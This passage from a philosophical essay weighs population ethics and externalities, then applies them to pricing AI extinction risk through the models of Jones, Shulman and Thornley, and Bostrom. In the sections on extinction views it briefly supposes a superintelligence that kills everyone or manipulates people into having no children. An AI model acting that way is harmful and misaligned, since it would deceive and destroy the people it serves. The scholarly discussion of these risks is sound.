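Overlapping lives allow only limited compensation. Ann can consume only goods that exist during her lifetime, so later generations can compensate her mainly by letting her use up more of what she would otherwise have left to them. This limit holds however many people might live in the future and however glad they would be to exist.

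## Costs that fall on no one in particular

If an externality is a cost to someone else (premise 1), and Cal loses nothing by never existing, there seems to be no reason to charge Ann for his absence. Someone who rejects premise 1 can still want her to pay, because the outcome without him is worse.

### The gap between private and social product

The Paretian account of externalities starts with an affected person. A tenant above a bar would pay to stop the music, so she and the owner would both prefer some other arrangement. If nobody lived upstairs, no such arrangement would exist and the noise would not be inefficient. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) also starts with affected people, since his subject is firms whose actions have "harmful effects on others". He notes that economists usually analyse these cases as Pigou did, by looking for a difference between private and social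 product.

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou compares what an investor gets from an extra unit of resources with what everyone, including the investor, gets from it. One of his examples is a farmer near the end of a lease who takes so much out of the land that it yields less for years afterwards. We can measure that loss by comparing what the land yields with what it would have yielded, without knowing who will farm it next. Pigou treats the value of the social product as a money measure of satisfaction, which he adds up across all the uses of a resource.

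This suggests a definition of external cost that doesn't mention victims:

external cost = decision-maker's gain − change in social welfare

For Ann's project, this again gives 5 if social welfare includes only her and Ben, and 65 if it also includes Cal. We can calculate these figures without deciding whether Cal is worse off. We only have to decide whether a total that includes his welfare is the right measure of how good the outcome is.

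Although Pigou's method doesn't require victims, his explanation of the gap does, so it would be wrong to call him an opponent of premise 1. He says that part of the product comes "as a positive or negative item, to other people", and that nobody can make them pay for a benefit or enforce compensation for a harm.

The method also requires much more than a Pareto comparison. Golosov and colleagues point out that their efficiency criteria need only each person's own ranking of the alternatives, so many population sizes can be efficient. A social welfare function usually picks a single best population, but only if we can compare different people's welfare and say how much an added life is worth.

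If Cal's absence is a cost that nobody bears, it is not an externality by Arrow's definition. A charge of 65 will stop Ann whatever we call it, but the name affects how we can justify the charge. Correcting an ordinary externality can leave everybody better off, with suitable payments. Stopping Ann's project leaves her and Ben worse off by 15 in total, and if premise 3 is true, nobody would have been worse off if she had gone ahead. The charge therefore requires existing people to sacrifice for a better outcome. The 5 is also easier to defend than the other 60, because Ben can tell us what his loss is worth to him, while the 60 depends on a disputed theory of value. Some people think governments may stop us from harming one another but may not force us to improve the world, so they could accept the smaller charge and reject the larger one.

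The best response is probably to accept premise 1 as a definition but deny that it settles what Ann should pay. Cal's absence can be a social cost that she has no private reason to consider, even if it isn't an externality.

### A thousand years without children

Parfit describes a case in which nobody alive loses. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the longer life, and human history ends when they die. The case resembles Glover's infertility pill, except that people benefit more from their choice.

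Some pessimists think it would not be bad if our successors never existed, because they think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to start new ones. Parfit finds their view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but not for a future in which people could prevent most suffering. Some optimists think most lives are worth living but agree with the pessimists' conclusion, because they believe an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for someone. Parfit calls this belief deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Our successors might have a million or a billion years to achieve things, here and elsewhere in the galaxy, and he thinks it would probably be very much worse if they never existed.

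The loss depends on how long history would otherwise have lasted. Suppose each year of life is worth one unit of welfare, people normally live for 80 years, and the population stays the same size. Each person who lives for a thousand years then replaces a succession of 12.5 people who would have had the same 1,000 units between them. Total welfare over the first thousand years is therefore the same either way, and the whole loss comes later. Someone who thinks it would be bad to skip even the next few generations must be relying on something other than total welfare.

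Parfit explains why this outcome is bad by appealing to his Wide Principle rather than to an impersonal loss. He says that the long lives would be much less good for us than humanity's survival would be for very many future people. On his account, the outcome lacks a huge number of benefits to people, although nobody exists who goes without them. For a regulator, this is much like an impersonal loss, because the outcome is worse but no one is worse off.

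Another answer is that the loss falls on the world. If we have a reason to regret the end of history, it seems that we must have it for the sake of something that exists and is worse off. The people who are never born don't exist, and the people who chose long lives gained. The world fits the three premises well because it is something other than Ann, it exists whether or not she goes ahead, and its history can be worse than it would otherwise have been.

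Someone with a person-affecting view will reply that the world can't bear a cost. It has no experiences or preferences, so nothing is bad for it in the way that noise is bad for a tenant. Saying that the world loses then just means that the outcome is worse. This reply seems right, since anyone who doubts that an outcome can be worse without being worse for a person will also doubt that the world can lose.

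Defenders of person-affecting views still have to explain why so many people find Parfit's case disturbing. They can say that people alive now care about posterity, or that readers imagine a lonely last generation and so aren't imagining a case in which nobody loses anything. If either explanation is right, the loss falls on people who exist.

We can separate the end of history from the deaths by comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The step from the second to the third adds only a quarter as many deaths as the step from the first to the second, but it also ends history. Someone can think the first step makes the bigger difference and still think extinction adds a great deal. If the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, the comparison would be closer to Parfit's case, but our reaction might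 still come partly from sympathy for people who wanted children.

### What Ann would have to pay

To put a figure on Cal's absence, an impersonal theory has to say how much a life adds to the value of an outcome. Total utilitarianism adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

V is the value of the outcome, n is the number of people, and w₁ is the first person's welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a constant c, the critical level, for each person:

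V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

Adding someone makes the outcome better if their welfare is above c and worse if it is below c. Broome regards the two formulas as versions of a single theory, because we can choose where to put the zero on a scale of welfare. If we put it at the critical level, the second formula becomes the first. But in the examples about Ann and Cal, zero already marks the point above which a life is worth living for the person who has it, so c is how far above that point a life must be to improve the outcome.

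In the mixed case, where c is the critical level, the value of the outcome is 160 − 3c if Ann holds back and 115 − 2c if she goes ahead. Her project therefore changes the value by c − 45. Since Ann gains 20, the external cost is 20 − (c − 45), or 65 − c. Ben's loss accounts for 5 of this and Cal's absence for 60 − c. The charge equals the external cost, so it exceeds Ann's gain only if c is below 45.

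| Critical level | Charge for Ben's loss | Charge for Cal's absence | Total charge | Ann's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 60 | 65 | Holds back |
| 20 | 5 | 40 | 45 | Holds back |
| 40 | 5 | 20 | 25 | Holds back |
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 20 | Indifferent |
| 50 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Goes ahead |
| 70 | 5 | −10 | −5 | Goes ahead, with a subsidy |

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's view also led to a threshold of 45, but that threshold applied to the level at which living is exactly as good for Cal as never existing. The calculation here doesn't require comparing living with never existing.

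The result is not very sensitive to how we add up welfare. Broome allows for a prioritarian version, in which an extra unit of welfare counts for less the better off its recipient is. If we use the square root of each person's welfare, the threshold rises only from 45 to about 46. Average utilitarianism would make a larger difference, because the critical level would then be the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives. Broome rejects it partly because whether a birth this century improved the world would depend on how well people lived in the Stone Age.

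A regulator might want to reduce the charge because Cal would live later than Ann and Ben. If his welfare counted for a fraction d of theirs and c was zero, the charge would be 5 + 60d, and Ann would go ahead if d was below a quarter. Economists have a good reason to discount goods such as rice, because later people will probably be richer and benefit less from them. Broome argues that this doesn't justify discounting people's welfare itself. Those who favour discounting welfare usually want to give more weight to people who are close to them in time, not to rank past lives above present ones. But a government that followed them would change its standard as time passed, so in 2020 it could rightly adopt a policy that it knew it would rightly condemn in 2023.

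### Why added lives may not be neutral

None of these figures is correct if adding a good life is neutral, as in Narveson's slogan. Official evaluations often treat it as neutral. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence measures the benefit of longer lives in quality-adjusted life years. When it considered fertility treatment in 2013, it gave no value to the lives of the resulting children, partly on the ground that we can't improve someone's quality of life by conceiving them. Broome replies that those lives might have a different sort of value, and that leaving them out in effect values them at zero.

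Most people who share the intuition limit it to a range of lives. They think it would be bad to create someone miserable and perhaps good to create someone whose life would go outstandingly well, but that anything in between is neutral. On a strong version of this view, adding a person within the range is exactly as good as not adding them. Broome rejects the strong version by the same reasoning as in Roberts's example of Jamie, concluding that at most one level of welfare can be exactly neutral. If creating Cal at a welfare level of 20 and creating him at 60 were both exactly neutral, the two resulting worlds would be equally good, although he is much better off in one of them.

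A weaker version is only the claim that adding someone in the range makes the world neither better nor worse. It avoids the contradiction because we may be unable to rank worlds with different populations. But another of Broome's arguments shows that it doesn't justify leaving added people out of an evaluation. The numbers below are an adaptation of that argument to Ann, Ben and Cal.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
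|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50 | 50 | never exists |
| World 2 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| World 3 | 50 | 45 | 40 |

An evaluator who ignores Cal will say that world 1 is better than world 3, because Ben has 5 more. World 3 is better than world 2, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. So world 1 must be better than world 2. But the only difference between those two worlds is that Cal exists in world 2, with a welfare of 20, and adding Cal was supposed to make it no worse.

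The weak version also has an odd implication. If world 2 is not worse than world 1, and world 3 is better than world 2, then world 3 is not worse than world 1. Yet moving from world 1 to world 3 harms Ben and adds a supposedly neutral life, which ought to make things worse. Broome calls this neutrality greedy because it can cancel out losses that are definitely bad. It can also cancel out gains, so a climate policy that saved very many lives might not count as an improvement if it also changed the size of the population.

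Greedy neutrality would prevent a regulator from setting a definite charge. A standard way to represent a neutral range is to treat each level within it as the critical level in turn, and call one outcome better than another only if it is better at every level. If the range runs from 0 to 40, Ann's project is worse at every level, so we can still say that her charge should be high enough to stop it. If the range runs from 20 to 50, the charge could be anything from 15 to 45, and going ahead is neither better nor worse than holding back.

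Broome's case against neutrality is strong if we must rank outcomes by how good they are, regardless of which other outcomes were available. Roberts rejects that condition, and Frick's view is about our reasons rather than the ranking of outcomes. So the argument does not rule out every person-affecting view, but it does rule out the common practice of giving added people a value of zero.

### Where to set the critical level

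A low critical level leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level c is zero, a thousand people at 90 have a value of 90,000, and a hundred thousand people at 1 have a value of 100,000. The second population is therefore better, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. If c is 20, the first population has a value of 70,000 and the second minus 1.9 million.

Raising the critical level makes the conclusion milder but doesn't remove it. With c at 20, a population of 70,001 people at 21 is still better than a thousand people at 90, though this may be easier to accept because a life at 21 is well above zero. But a high critical level also has the unpleasant implication that adding one miserable person can be better than adding ten people whose lives are worth living. Adding ten people at 10 lowers the value of the outcome by 100, while adding one person at minus 30 lowers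 it by only 50.

Parfit at first rejected his Wide Principles because they seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, but later decided that one of them could help avoid it. The problem is therefore not limited to theories that treat the value of a life as impersonal.

Some hedonists would set the critical level at the value of a life with no good or bad experiences, such as one spent entirely in a coma. Broome doubts this, because adding one fleeting pleasure to such a life would then be enough to make it better that the person had lived. He leaves the level open and suggests it may be indeterminate. He also cites Arrhenius's proofs that various sets of attractive intuitions about population are inconsistent, so any theory will have some implications that are hard to accept.

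In the mixed case, Cal's life is so good that people who disagree about the critical level can still agree about Ann, provided they all put it below 45. If future lives were only slightly better than the critical level, a small disagreement could reverse the verdict on all of them. A billion people at 25 add 5 billion to the value of an outcome if the critical level is 20 and subtract 5 billion if it is 30, so an event that prevented their existence would have an enormous external cost in the first case and an enormous external benefit in the second.

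### Decisions not to have children

Suppose a couple decides not to have a child whose life would be at 60. If Cal's absence is an external cost of 60 − c, so is the absence of their child. By the reasoning that led to a charge on Ann, everyone who stays childless should pay one too, and so should parents who stop at two. Most people find this absurd, which is a strong reason to doubt that a life that never begins can be an external cost. The question is an old one in utilitarian thought, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* lists Narveson's 1967 work on obligations of reproduction among the important contributions.

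Economists accept that births have external costs and benefits, but they usually mean effects on other people. Golosov and colleagues mention pollution as a harmful effect and the spread of knowledge as a beneficial one. They add that Keynes thought England's population was growing too slowly in the 1920s, and that this was reducing invention. A government could tax or subsidise births for reasons like these without supposing that unborn children lose anything. But the additional charge of 60 − c for the child's own life seems absurd.

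One reply is that a cost need not create a duty. Broome says that his theory concerns only how good outcomes are, and that draconian population policies could be wrong even if they were beneficial, because they damage people's freedom. Parfit points out that we can avoid harming people by doing nothing, but can benefit them only by acting. A defender of the charge on Ann could therefore call a birth an external benefit that deserves a subsidy, rather than call childlessness an external cost that deserves a tax.

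The reply that nobody has a duty to create people answers the accusation that childless people are doing wrong. It is less helpful to a regulator, since a subsidy of 20 for having a child and a tax of 20 for not having one give the couple the same incentive. Ann could also use the reply to ask why she has to pay for Cal.

The couple decline to give their own bodies and years to creating someone, whereas Ann prevents other people from having Cal. We are often free to refuse to do something ourselves but not to stop others from doing it. This distinction is sensible, but it protects the freedom of Cal's parents, who already exist. If it explains why Ann should pay and the couple shouldn't, the value of Cal's life is not the only reason for the charge.

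A further reply is that having children places heavy burdens on parents. The formula already includes these burdens, because the outcome with the child is better only if the parents' total loss is less than 60 − c. If the critical level c is 40, a couple who would lose 25 by having a child make the outcome better by remaining childless. If c is zero, their loss would have to exceed 60 for childlessness to be better, and that is more than Ann's or Ben's lifetime welfare in the pure case. So the reply works well only if c is fairly high, but c must still be below 45 for Ann's project to be worse.

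People who prefer a lower critical level can say that parents may give their own interests extra weight. Parfit separates the question of how much we must sacrifice to make things better from the question of whether things can be worse without being worse for anyone. But neither reply helps with a couple who would lose nothing by having a child. On Parfit's principle, it is wrong to make things go much worse when the alternative is worse for nobody and has no other moral flaw. The couple may therefore be obliged to have a child, at least if the absence of one good life counts as "much worse". Defenders should probably accept that such a couple have some reason to have a child. This is less absurd than it sounds, since hardly anyone is so indifferent, and a couple who were might well see the child's happiness as a reason.

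The last reply is that extinction is much larger in scale than one couple's decision not to have a child. That is a good practical reason for governments to treat the two differently, since charging people for every child they don't have would be intrusive and achieve little. But in the formulas, scale only multiplies the cost of each absent life. If that cost is zero, the total is zero even for a trillion absent lives. If it is 60 − c, the couple's decision also has a cost of 60 − c.

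The difference between one couple and a whole generation having no children could matter more if the end of human history would be bad in ways that can't be measured by adding up individual lives. Broome allows that the value of the world may depend on things other than people's wellbeing, though he sets them aside. If one of these is the continuation of science, art and civilisation, a childless generation would end that, while a single childless couple would have almost no effect on it.

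This seems the best answer to the objection, because it explains why people who are untroubled by a neighbour without children can still be horrified by a planet without them. But it abandons the original calculation, in which the loss from extinction was the sum of the lives that never begin. The loss might now hardly depend on whether a billion or a trillion people were missing. It would not include Cal's 60, so the charge on Ann would fall back to 5 unless civilisation depended on his birth.

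## What AI extinction risk costs existing people, and what possible people add

Ben lost only 5 because the example was set up that way. If an AI system killed everyone, more than eight billion people would be in Ben's position, and each would lose the rest of their life. Economists can estimate that loss without settling whether Cal loses anything by never existing.

### The price of a one percent risk

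Governments already put a price on small risks of death. Researchers estimate it from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work, or from what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of around $10 million.

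*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this figure to AI. At $10 million per life, the average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). For 330 million Americans, the total is $33 trillion. If 5,000 people own or work for the company that creates the risk, the risk to their own lives accounts for $500 million of that total. This part is a private cost because they would die too, and the remaining 99.998 percent is external.

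The $33 trillion is only a rough guide, because the estimates behind it come from much smaller risks and few people could hand over $100,000. Jones therefore builds a model in which safety competes with other spending. A representative person with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. After a period of several years, an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

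u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Here u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the life that remains after the period, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best level of spending, another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)βV

In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk from AI is 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Any catastrophe would come after ten years. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

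| Change to the baseline | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that vary these assumptions, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Jones placed zero value on future generations in all of these calculations.

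The percentages measure how much safety is worth buying, which is different from the external cost. If nothing could reduce the risk, the best amount to spend on safety would be zero, but a company that created the risk would still impose a cost of $100,000 on each person. The model contains no externality, because a single representative person makes every decision. Jones discusses externalities only in the conclusion, where he writes that AI laboratories' actions clearly have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, but doesn't work out the tax.

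The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions whether AI risk is similar enough to Covid for this method. People could count the pandemic's deaths, and the cost of limiting them was fairly clear, whereas an AI catastrophe is more speculative and nobody knows exactly what the spending would achieve. He also asks whether human extinction is the same thing as the death of all individuals. In Jones's baseline it is, because the only loss from extinction is the rest of existing people's lives.

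### Adding future generations to the model

Jones adds a term W to V to include future generations. In his example, W covers a future population as large as today's, and each new life is worth twice the remaining life of a forty-year-old. The optimal level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, and the average across the simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent.

Jones calls the term mathematically straightforward but says choosing its size raises complicated philosophical issues. The model doesn't resolve these issues, so someone who thinks Cal's absence is no loss of any kind will set W at zero, while a total utilitarian will include everyone who might ever live. The last two rows below come from solving Jones's equation for larger future populations, with his other baseline values unchanged.

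| Future people counted, relative to today's population | Best spending, percent of GDP a year | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 67 percent |
| Equal | 29.5 | 87 percent |
| 10 times | 49 | 97 percent |
| 100 times | 68 | 99 percent |

Counting 100 times today's population would require present people to spend 68 percent of their income on safety for ten years, leaving less than a third to live on. But the first 15.8 percent provides most of the safety. Raising spending from 15.8 to 68 percent of income lowers the chance of extinction only from 0.67 percent to just over 0.5 percent.

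Possible people make a bigger difference when the risk to existing people is too small to justify any spending. With a risk of 0.1 percent, the best choice in Jones's model is to spend nothing if W is zero, but about 5 percent of GDP if W covers one future population the size of today's.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a set of precautions would pass the tests American agencies already use. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put the average American's chance of dying in one of these catastrophes over the next decade at about 1 percent.

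The precautions include vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, so the precautions would lower each American's risk of dying in one by about 0.055 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

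About 80 percent of the life-years saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The rest would go to children born before the catastrophe, who, unlike Cal, could be killed by it. The $646 billion includes nothing for people the catastrophe would prevent from being born.

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, since nobody can measure how much a precaution lowers the chance of something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more likely. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail the test. The AI part of the package looks easier to justify, because it accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. By the same arithmetic, it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000.

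Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on the value of possible people. If the absence of future generations were an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice could be worth making for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They also argue that such a policy would hardly be safer than one that passes ordinary cost-benefit tests, because the most effective precautions already pass those tests. Jones's model supports this when the risk is 1 percent, because the additional spending reduces the risk so little, but not when the risk is so low that existing people would not pay for any precautions.

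### A gamble that could lengthen most lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only existing people, but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

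His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old is now, their yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 percent, and they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

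(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because the 1,400 years people could expect with superintelligence are 35 times the 40 they can expect without it. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33 percent. The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. Under Bostrom's formula with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth less than twice as much as the 40, and the threshold is about 44 percent.

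Launching now and never launching are not the only options, since developers could wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting costs lives too, because people keep dying of other causes. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With his death rates and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, developers should launch when the chance of killing everyone is about 19 percent. If it is 50 percent today, that means waiting about nine years.

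| Choice | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 years |
| Launch now | 50 percent | 700 years |
| Wait about nine years | 19 percent | 910 years |

The external effect of launching now therefore depends on the alternative. Launching now gives each existing person 660 more expected years of life than never launching, but 210 fewer than waiting. If waiting is possible, a developer who launches now imposes a large external cost on existing people, even though they would be better off than if nobody had ever built the system.

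Existing people also have conflicting interests. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch. By the same formula, someone who expects to live five more years should want to launch once the risk is below 65 percent, while someone who expects to live another sixty should wait until it is 13 percent. A company that launched at 30 percent would benefit the first person and harm the second, which is an ordinary externality between existing people.

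### Why the two models point different ways

Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever we do and asks how much money to spend on making it safer. Bostrom asks whether and when to launch AI, in a model where making it safer takes time, during which people die. It would be consistent to spend a great deal on safety research and also to launch AI as soon as waiting any longer would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

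Bostrom's assumptions even strengthen the case for spending to reduce the risk. If success would give everyone 1,400 years of life, people killed in an accident would lose far more than the 40 years Jones assumes. Jones mentions that his earlier work, which asked whether to develop AI at all, found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. So Bostrom and Jones reach different conclusions mainly because they ask different questions.

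Spending money and taking time are hard to separate in practice. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops. If a company had to test a system for a year before releasing it, it would have to pay testers, and people would die of other causes during that year. Of these two effects, Jones's model would include only the salaries, and Bostrom's only the deaths.

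Jones and Bostrom also measure the value of life differently. Jones uses what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, whereas most of Bostrom's basic results add up expected years of life. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, and he adjusts some of his models for this reluctance. Economists normally use people's own preferences to determine what counts as a cost. By that standard, if most people would refuse a gamble that raised their life expectancy, forcing it on them would impose an external cost.

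The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection. He thinks the average person would find it outrageous to run even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to a thousand. He also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. This seems a reasonable demand, because nobody could opt out of the risk the way a patient can refuse surgery.

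Suppose that in 1900 somebody had offered everyone alive a 10 percent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of immediate death. Accepting would have raised their life expectancy, so by Bostrom's reasoning they should have done it, although we would then probably never have existed. Someone who thinks that merely possible people lose nothing can reply that nobody would have been worse off if we had never existed. But many people will find it hard to believe that our existence should have counted for nothing in that decision.

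Bostrom writes that he is leaving the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work, and that his models don't on their own support any particular policy. Häggström thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for what he chose to publish first. That complaint is a little harsh, since philosophers commonly work out what a view implies without endorsing it. But Bostrom also says in his conclusion that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this holds only if possible people don't count, and a reader could easily miss that condition.

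### People who want humanity to continue

Existing people may lose something besides their lives, because many of them want humanity to continue. Suppose Ben would pay 8 to ensure that Cal exists. Ann's project then costs Ben 13 instead of 5. Ann gains 20, so she would still pay the charge and go ahead. She would stop if Ben would pay more than 15 to ensure that Cal exists. In the pure case, preventing Cal's existence would have an external cost of 8, whether or not Cal loses anything.

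Almost every view in the dispute can count this harm, because the person who suffers it exists. Frick can count it because Ben's welfare gives us reasons in a way that Cal's doesn't, and Finneron-Burns accepts psychological trauma as a reason extinction would be wrong.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains why the loss could be large. In a passage that Torres (2025) quotes in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, he argues that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. People who love singing or friendship therefore have a reason to be dismayed if all singing and friendship are about to end. Scheffler thinks many of us would become despondent and detached if we knew extinction was near. Torres adds that people comfort one another in ordinary disasters by saying it isn't the end of the world, which would be untrue in this case.

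If the loss consists only of distress, an instant extinction without warning would not cause it. On a view that counts unfulfilled preferences as losses, Ben would lose something even if he never found out. Shulman and Thornley draw on Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. American law has precedents for this, such as the Department of Justice counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

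Shulman and Thornley apply this to refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The $5 figure is hypothetical. That spending would be enough to build extensive refuges, but over a decade it would total $16.5 billion, about 3 percent of the $517 billion that the larger package is worth to Americans alive today.

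This cost disappears if people stop caring. If Ben loses interest in whether Cal exists, Ann's charge falls from 13 to 5, although Cal's life would have been just as good. Ann could save money by persuading Ben that the future doesn't matter, if doing so cost her less than 8. Finneron-Burns accepts the corresponding conclusion about wrongness. Torres quotes her as saying that extinction would not be wrong if permitting it had no involuntary negative effects on current people's interests.

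People's concern for posterity also depends on what they are asked to consider. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity narrowly survived. The proportion rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. A regulator basing a charge on these attitudes would have to decide which of the three questions to ask.

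It is also odd to treat such concern only as a cost to the person who has it. Ben may want Cal to exist because he believes Cal's life would be good, not because he expects to feel sad otherwise. If he is right, Ann's charge should probably reflect the value of Cal's life as well as Ben's interest in it. If he is wrong, Ann would be paying for his mistake. Governments can still have good democratic reasons to respect what citizens care about, but citizens' willingness to pay doesn't show how much the future is worth.

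### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct to sort views about a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early death. On *equivalence views*, that is all that could be bad about extinction. On *further-loss views*, the absence of future people, or the end of science, art and other things of value, would also be bad. *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that a world without humans would be better than the one we have, usually because it would contain no human suffering or would spare the rest of nature.

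| View | Superintelligence violently kills everyone | Superintelligence persuades everyone, without coercion, to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Worse still, because of what never happens afterwards | Very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, but the result is better | Good |

The calculations by Jones, Shulman and Thornley, and Bostrom measure the kind of loss that equivalence views recognise. Jones's W is a further loss. Pro-extinctionists would make W negative, but most would still object to the killing. David Benatar, who thinks coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if people choose to stop having children.

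Torres holds a qualified equivalence view and doubts the arguments that superintelligence is likely to kill us. Torres still thinks that people who accept an equivalence view have very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe, because eight billion deaths would be almost unimaginably terrible. These people would disagree about a superintelligence that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Those who think that death harms the person who dies would still call it very bad, while those who follow Epicurus in denying this would have little to object to.

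The case in which a superintelligence persuades everyone to stop wanting humanity to survive is awkward for anyone who relies on existing people's concern for posterity. People who would have paid to keep humanity going no longer would, so the external cost would be zero. That may be the right result if the arguments were good. If the system had manipulated people, they could complain about the manipulation, but they would no longer suffer any loss that depended on wanting humanity to survive.

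### Lives prevented and lives made possible

Anyone who charges a developer for the lives that extinction would prevent must also credit it for the lives that AI makes possible. Cal's absence can count as a loss only because his life would have been worth having. The lives of people who will exist only if AI succeeds would also be worth having, so they count as a gain.

The credit could be larger than the charge. Let p be the risk of extinction, N₀ the number of future people without superintelligence, and N₁ the number if it succeeds, and suppose that each life adds the same value. Launching changes the expected number of future lives by

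(1 − p)N₁ − N₀

This is positive when p is below 1 − N₀/N₁, which is Bostrom's threshold with numbers of people in place of years of life. If success would make the future population a thousand times larger, launching would increase the expected number of lives at any extinction risk below 99.9 percent. Torres cites much larger estimates of the future population, Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people if humanity lasts another ten million years and a longtermist figure of at least 10⁵⁸ if our descendants include digital people living in computers across the universe.

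Paying a company to take a 99 percent risk of killing everyone would be absurd, but the absurdity comes partly from assuming that the only alternative is never to launch. If the company waits and launches a safer system, nearly all those future people can still exist. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best from an impersonal perspective if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, waiting ten years would use up one part in 100 million of that time, so the wait would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

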